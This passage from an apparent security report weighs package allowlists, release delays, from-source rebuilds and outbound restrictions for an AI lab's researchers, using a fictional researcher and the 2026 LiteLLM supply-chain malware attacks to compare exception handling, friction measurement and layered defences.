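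Ruth is in much the same position as Herley's users. She loses almost 37 hours a year, while most of the benefit goes to her employer. She may therefore resent the control even though it is well worthwhile for the company.

### Who can approve an exception, and for how long

A company can't write all its exceptions in advance, because people discover which ones they need when the control blocks them. In the study by Tanaka and colleagues, only 5 of 251 release-delay settings exempted particular packages, and maintainers had added four of those exemptions after adopting the delay.

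Google also found that it couldn't approve every exception by hand. It let permanent staff grant themselves exceptions but required temporary workers to ask through a manager (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023, *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust*). According to *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (McDonald and Harl, 2019), users who need an exception on a Google device can make some changes themselves and need approval for others, and some changes lower the device's trust level.

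Ruth's employer could combine these ideas. The times below are illustrative.

| Request | Who decides | Target time | When the exception ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new package version, for a workspace without long-lived credentials | Automatic checks | 15 minutes | When the version is old enough for the normal rule |
| A new package version, for a workspace that can submit cluster jobs | The security engineer on call | One hour | When the version is old enough for the normal rule |
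| Access to a new outside site | A security engineer and Ruth's team leader | One working day | After 30 days, or 14 days without use |
| A tool that can't work with a control | The team that runs the control | One week | After 90 days, unless somebody renews it |

If 500 researchers each made one request a week and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 83 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs. If automatic checks settled four out of five requests, reviewing the rest would take about 17 hours a week.

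Requiring a person to review everything can slow work badly. After several outages in October 2020, the messaging company Slack required engineers to review changes to its build and configuration code live over Zoom. Lemaire, in *Thawing the Great Code Slush*, reports that the reviews were still going on five months later and had severely slowed the infrastructure team's work. Slack was trying to prevent outages, not intrusions, but reviewing packages by hand could cause similar delays.

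Colleagues can share some of the work of approving software. According to slides from North Pole Security, which now maintains Google's Santa tool for controlling which programs run on Macs, Google found central allowlists "not feasible at scale" and let staff vote on software instead. Voting can identify a useful program that the security team has never heard of, but it would have been a poor defence against the malicious LiteLLM releases, because people would have voted for a library they already trusted.

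Sometimes Ruth can give up access instead of asking for an exception. Ladenheim and King, two Google engineers, write that Google lets users choose a device tier, so someone who wants more control over their laptop can accept less access to company data.

### What to log and what to keep blocked

For each exception, the log should record who requested it and why, the package's exact version and hash or the site's address, the machines covered, who approved it, when it ends and each time it is used. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that a company with good enough logs can automatically end exceptions that nobody uses. They also recommend that the team supporting an exception decide who is eligible for it, so that people don't collect exceptions they don't need.

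A reviewer may be tempted to approve anything for a desperate colleague at eleven at night, so the form shouldn't offer exceptions for the following:

- copying unreleased model weights to a laptop
- giving machines that can load weights unrestricted internet access
- installing a version that PyPI has quarantined
- turning off logging
- approving one's own request

Malware running under Ruth's account could also fill in the form, so she should have to touch her hardware key to submit it, and the approver should call her before granting anything that affects the cluster. That call would also help if an attacker had taken over a second employee's account, as in October's LiteLLM attack, unless the attacker controlled the approver's account.

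*BeyondCorp: Building a Healthy Fleet* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) gives another reason for making exceptions expire. If people keep renewing one, the control isn't working and the company should redesign it or reconsider its purpose. For example, if 40 researchers renew an exception for the same experiment tracker every month, the company should probably run a tracker on its own network.

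### A library released this morning

Suppose Gradelark, an invented library for scoring models' answers, releases version 3.2 at 9:00 to fix a bug that marks some correct answers as wrong. Ruth needs the fix for a paper due at midnight, but her employer's mirror holds back new releases for seven days. Versions exempted from this wait must still be at least six hours old unless they fix a security flaw.

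1. At 10:00, Ruth asks for the latest version and gets 3.1 without an error message. She reruns her evaluation, sees the same wrong scores and finds out why at 10:40.
2. At 10:45, she requests version 3.2 for a workspace without long-lived credentials. She names her project and deadline, and touches her hardware key.
3. By 10:50, the automatic checks have confirmed the expected source and found no known malware. But version 3.2 needs a small new dependency that appeared on PyPI yesterday, so the form sends the request to the security engineer on call.
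4. At 11:30, the engineer has read the dependency's code and approves both packages by exact version and hash, starting at 15:00.
5. At 15:00, Ruth installs them and reruns her evaluation, with nine hours left.

She loses most of the afternoon to the six-hour minimum, but the wait is useful. If Gradelark 3.2 were malicious and PyPI took as long to quarantine it as it took with LiteLLM in March, an 11:30 install would come two minutes before the quarantine. A six-hour wait would have avoided the malicious releases of TanStack, LiteLLM, axios, Telnyx and Nx, but not the longer-lasting attacks.

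The exception doesn't let Ruth use version 3.2 on the cluster. If her paper is about an unreleased model, she can generate the model's answers on the cluster and score them in her workspace, provided the company lets the answers leave the cluster. If it doesn't, she could copy the few corrected lines into her own scoring code and ask a colleague to review them.

After seven days, the normal rule allows both packages, so the exception ends and nobody has to remove it. If PyPI withdraws version 3.2 on the second day, staff can use the log to identify Ruth's workspace as the one to delete and to find which credentials it could reach.

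### How to measure friction

A company can only tell what a control costs if it starts measuring before it introduces the control.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failed installs | Which rules refuse which packages | Installs that succeed with an older version, and packages people never try |
| Time from request to approval | How long people wait | Requests that people don't bother to file |
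| Workspace start time | The wait before a session begins | Time spent reloading data and setting up tools |
| Number and age of exemptions | Where a control doesn't suit people's work | Workarounds that nobody has reported |
| Researchers' own reports | Experiments they abandoned and rules they avoided | Anything they are afraid to admit |

Ruth's first attempt to install Gradelark 3.2 wouldn't count as a failed install, although it cost her 40 minutes.

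Approval times can be short for most requests and still very long for a few. If nine requests take ten minutes each and the tenth takes three days, the median is ten minutes but the average is over seven hours. The person who waited three days is the most likely to use a personal laptop next time, so the security team should look closely at the slowest requests.

A fall in requests can mean the control fits people's work better or that people have stopped asking. Kirlappos and colleagues found that security staff and senior managers usually couldn't see workarounds. A security team can look for indirect signs, such as a research group that publishes as much as before but downloads far fewer packages through the mirror. Anonymous surveys may reveal more, especially if they ask about specific events, like whether someone gave up on an experiment last month because of a control.

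Low friction can also mean that the control isn't working. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had used the wrong name for its release-delay setting, so the setting didn't delay any releases. That project could still have looked excellent on every measure in the table.

Conference deadlines and new hires also change the numbers. To separate their effects from the control's, the company can introduce the control to half the researchers first and compare the two groups over the same weeks.

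OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts give no figure for lost research time, so they do little to help a security team set expectations. The team could at least compare its support requests with the figures that Peck and colleagues gave for Google's migration.

### Whom to protect first

King and colleagues describe starting new controls in monitor mode, also called report-only mode, which records what a control would block without blocking it. Google's network simulator did the same. This shows what will break, but if another malicious LiteLLM release appeared during the trial, the company would have a better record of the attack and wouldn't have stopped it. The trial should therefore have an end date from the start.

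Starting with volunteers protects a few people and lets the company test the control on real work, but it leaves everyone else unprotected. Volunteers are also probably more patient than their colleagues, so their reports may make the control seem less disruptive than it is. King and colleagues prefer test groups that are likely to expose problems. For example, they might test a USB-auditing program on hardware engineers, who often connect custom equipment. An AI developer could pick researchers who compile their own GPU libraries.

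Applying a new control first to the people who can reach the model weights protects the most valuable target soonest. Their work may also be the hardest to adapt to the control, and a mistake could interrupt an expensive training run. Attackers can still get in through everyone else, as they did through two OpenAI laptops that were waiting for new settings. If the attackers then change shared code, the people with access to the weights may run it.

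According to McDonald and Harl, Google also gives controls to randomly chosen groups first, which makes it easier to compare people with and without a control. North Pole Security's slides show new versions of Santa going to 1% of machines, then 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and all of them.

The best rollout order depends on how much a mistake could break. A release delay on the mirror breaks little, so it can cover everyone on the first day. Outbound restrictions can stop a training run, so it's safer to run them in report-only mode for two weeks, then enforce them for people with access to weights, and then add everyone else in random groups over the next few weeks.

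The exception form has to work before the control blocks anyone. King and colleagues also recommend some flexibility in the rules themselves, such as a grace period for installing non-critical patches, because people look for workarounds when strict rules break their work.

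## Where would each design have stopped the LiteLLM attack?

An allowlist of exact versions, a release delay or a from-source rebuild would each have been enough to keep the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 from reaching Ruth. The other designs would have let it in, though some would have reduced the damage.

Suppose Ruth has none of these protections. Her workspace is a Linux container on the company's Kubernetes cluster, and nobody ever rebuilds it. It installs packages straight from PyPI, can contact any website, and holds long-lived cloud keys and her GitHub login. It also holds a service account token, a credential that lets programs in a container manage the cluster. Ruth's token has far more rights than her work requires.

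### Six stages on 24 March

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 10:52 UTC, and Ruth installs it at 11:00.

1. Install: Ruth wants to try a plugin for her code editor. The plugin needs LiteLLM, so the installer fetches the newest version, although she never asked for it. Callum McMahon, who raised the alarm, got the malware in much the same way, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*.
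2. Start-up code: The next time Ruth runs any Python program, the malware starts too.
3. Credentials: The malware searches for more than 50 kinds of secret. If it finds an Amazon key in her settings, it also logs in to Amazon's storage services for passwords and copies what the key can open. It can therefore steal passwords that were never in her workspace.
4. Cluster: With the service account token, the malware copies secrets from across the cluster and starts a privileged container on every machine.
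5. Backdoor: It puts a small program in Ruth's home directory so that the attackers can get back in.
6. Data out: It encrypts what it has collected and sends it to a domain that resembles LiteLLM's own. The attackers had registered the domain a day earlier.

The malware may have done the last few steps in a different order, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

### Each design by itself

In this table, "Limits" means the stage still happens but gives the attacker less. A dash means the attack never gets that far. The table assumes LiteLLM was already on the allowlist of names, since it is a popular library with a good reputation.

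| Design alone | Install | Start-up code | Credentials | Cluster | Backdoor | Data out | Main friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of names | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Requests for unlisted packages |
| Allowlist of exact versions | Stops | – | – | – | – | – | Approval of every new version |
| Seven-day release delay | Stops | – | – | – | – | – | New features arrive late |
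| Attestation rule | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Lost libraries if the rule is strict |
| From-source rebuild | Stops | – | – | – | – | – | Failed builds |
| Ephemeral workspace | Continues | Continues | Limits | Continues | Limits | Limits | Reloading data and tools |
| Virtual desktop, package installed on the laptop | Continues | Continues | Limits | Stops | Continues | Limits | Typing delay and missing tools |
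| Virtual desktop, package installed on the desktop | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Typing delay and missing tools |
| Device trust | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Limits | Lockouts |
| Outbound restriction | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Limits | Stops | Requests for new sites |

These entries are inferences from the published behaviour of the malware and the designs, not test results. Two have some support from what happened on the day of the attack. LiteLLM reported that the attack didn't affect users of its official container image, which installs pinned versions of its dependencies, or people who installed the library from source on GitHub.

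Three of the designs stop the attack at installation. The allowlist blocks 1.82.8 because nobody has approved it in the eight minutes since the upload. The week-long release delay works because PyPI quarantined the release long before the delay ended. The rebuild works because the malicious code was in the uploaded file but not in the project's repository.

The attestation rule fails because LiteLLM didn't publish attestations in March, so the mirror had no expected source to check.

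An ephemeral workspace limits the theft if its credentials expire before the attackers use them. After LiteLLM's second compromise in October, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). A one-hour token copied at the start would have expired by then. Deleting the workspace in the evening removes its backdoor if the home directory is deleted too, but leaves the backdoors on the cluster's machines.

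A virtual desktop helps only if Ruth installs the plugin on her laptop, which holds few credentials and no service account token. The backdoor still works there. If she installs the plugin on the virtual desktop, the malware finds everything it found before.

With device trust, the malware still works from a machine that the company recognises, but some of the stolen logins later fail on the attackers' own computers.

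Outbound restriction is the only design in the table that lets the malware run freely and still stops the theft. It doesn't stop the cluster stage, because that traffic stays inside the company's network. The restriction also has to cover the cluster's machines, or the backdoors there could contact the attackers directly. The backdoor's server used the name of Checkmarx, a real security company, which Trend Micro interprets as an attempt to get past lists of approved domains. A list of exact domain names would still have blocked it.

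The cluster stage continues in most rows where the malware gets in, and the easiest way to stop it is to remove or restrict the service account token in Ruth's workspace, a measure separate from the designs. According to Trend Micro, the malware took over a cluster only if it found such a token. If Ruth's employer removed the token, or at least its right to read other teams' secrets and create privileged containers, this stage would stop or achieve very little in every row. Ruth would probably never notice, because submitting an experiment doesn't require those rights.

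### If the malware waits two months

Now suppose the attackers upload the same release, but without the bug that crashes machines, and its code only checks the date until 24 May. Trend Micro thinks that without the crash, even the real malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks. The Telnyx case suggests that this is too pessimistic for malware that acts at once, but that case may not apply to this version, which lies dormant at first.

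If nobody finds the malware in the first week, the release delay lets it in on 31 March. In that row, "Stops" and every dash after it become "Continues". The same happens with the allowlist of exact versions if somebody approves 1.82.8 during those two months, which is likely for a routine update to a trusted library. Ruth's lock file then makes things worse, because it ensures she gets the malicious version each time she sets up the project.

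The from-source rebuild still stops the attack, because the malicious code isn't in the repository no matter how much time passes. The outbound restriction still stops the data from leaving, unless somebody has approved the attackers' domain in the meantime.

Whether the ephemeral workspace stops the malware depends on what triggers it. If it activates two months after installation, a daily rebuild restarts the count every morning and it never activates. If it activates on a fixed date, the rebuild doesn't help and the row doesn't change, because Ruth's workspace reinstalls the same version each day and will have it installed on 24 May.

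The employer also has to keep the mirror's download records for much longer than two months.

### If the data leaves through permitted sites

Next, suppose the malware acts immediately, as it did in March, but sends data only to sites that Ruth's employer allows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* describes a case from August 2025. The malware in Nx, a tool for building software, created a public repository under the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data there, so the attackers didn't need their own server.

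If Ruth's workspace can upload to GitHub, only the outbound restriction's row changes. "Data out" goes from "Stops" to "Continues", and the backdoor goes from "Limits" to "Continues" because it can get its instructions from GitHub.

Blocking uploads to GitHub while allowing downloads stops theft through GitHub, but malware can still get instructions from it. According to the consultancy Ankura (2026), the backdoor in the October version of LiteLLM read a file on GitHub to learn which server to contact, and researchers saw only test values in the file before GitHub removed it. The backdoor would then have had to fetch its programs from that server, and an exact list would have blocked the connection. An attacker could avoid this by putting the programs on GitHub too. A fetch service that delivers only the files Ruth has requested would prevent this, but she would lose direct access to GitHub.

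An attacker who combines both changes gets past the release delay and the outbound restriction, and probably the exact-version list. Four designs stopped the original attack at some stage wherever Ruth installed LiteLLM, but only the rebuild also stops this version. An attacker who can also change the project's source code, as the xz attacker could, gets past the rebuild too.

### Three layers that each miss one attack in ten

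Ruth's employer can combine designs so that one catches what another misses. Suppose it uses a release delay, a from-source rebuild and an outbound restriction, each of which would miss 10% of attacks. The 10% is invented, because the table above doesn't give real miss rates.

If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through all three is:

10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

That is one attack in 1,000. But suppose that in 5% of attacks, one shared fault defeats all three layers at once. For example, the attacker might have taken over an administrator's account that controls both the mirror and the firewall. They could then cancel the delay, replace the rebuilt file and add their own server to the approved list. In the other 95% of attacks, the layers fail independently as before:

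5% + (95% × 0.1%) = 5.095%

About 51 attacks in 1,000 now get through, and nearly all of them do so because of the shared fault. (This adds the shared fault to each layer's own 10%. If the 10% already includes it, the result is 5.01%.)

A fourth layer that also misses 10% and depends on the same administrator account would lower the total only from 5.095% to about 5.01%. Halving the shared fault to 2.5% would lower the total to about 2.6%. A second administrator account for the firewall would therefore help the employer much more than another product, without adding another control for Ruth.

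An attacker who plans for several layers can also make them fail together. Malware that sleeps for two months and then uploads to GitHub gets past both the delay and the outbound restriction, even if they share no equipment or staff. A miss rate based on the hasty attacks of 2026 would therefore be too low for an attacker who has studied the company's defences.

### What the designs share

Several of the designs may depend on the same systems and people:

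- One identity system: Ruth's login opens her workspace, her virtual desktop and the form for requesting exceptions. An attacker who can issue logins can make a request as Ruth and approve it as the security engineer.
- One mirror: The allowlist, the release delay and the attestation rule may all be settings on one server. The images for ephemeral workspaces and the tools for rebuilding packages come through it too, so a flaw like those in Artifactory could weaken five designs at once.
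- One administrator group: If the same few people manage the mirror, the images and the firewall, malware on one of their laptops may be able to change all three.
- One cluster: If the workspaces, the build servers and the mirror run on the same Kubernetes cluster, a privileged container on each machine reaches them all.

LiteLLM's second compromise shows how a shared fault can defeat several controls, though a single incident can't supply a failure rate. After March, the project had added a private release repository, Trusted Publishing, signed container images and a rule that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

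Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to an old key, replacing the company's first explanation that a server's logs had leaked the engineers' tokens. On 27 May, somebody accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The company noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled that one. On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter the platform and copied a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the whole LiteLLM organisation. With that access, the attacker stole the tokens of two more engineers.

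The attacker then proposed a change to the release repository so that it would build from a malicious copy of LiteLLM. The approval requirement blocked the change until the attacker used the owner's token to switch the requirement off. The rule about the office laptop might have been another obstacle, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week to release bug fixes faster. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens for two. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

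Signing and Trusted Publishing didn't help, because they depended on the same pipeline that, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" the malware. Controls outside LiteLLM's GitHub organisation could still have caught it. Help Net Security reported that the container image's build record named a source repository one hyphen away from the real one, so a mirror that compared the names exactly could have refused the image. IT-Administrator reports that the official source code for the release was clean, so Ruth's employer could have built a safe version from it with its own build instructions.

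Separating these powers slows the response to an emergency. Jensen and Wang write that PyPI froze the malicious release at 13:23 UTC, but that the container images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to the container registry. A single administrator for both would have acted faster, but an attacker could then have gained control of both by stealing one account.

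Recovery was harder because LiteLLM couldn't be sure which accounts were safe. As soon as it suspected that the attacker was using its staff's GitHub accounts, it removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was confident the attacker hadn't touched.
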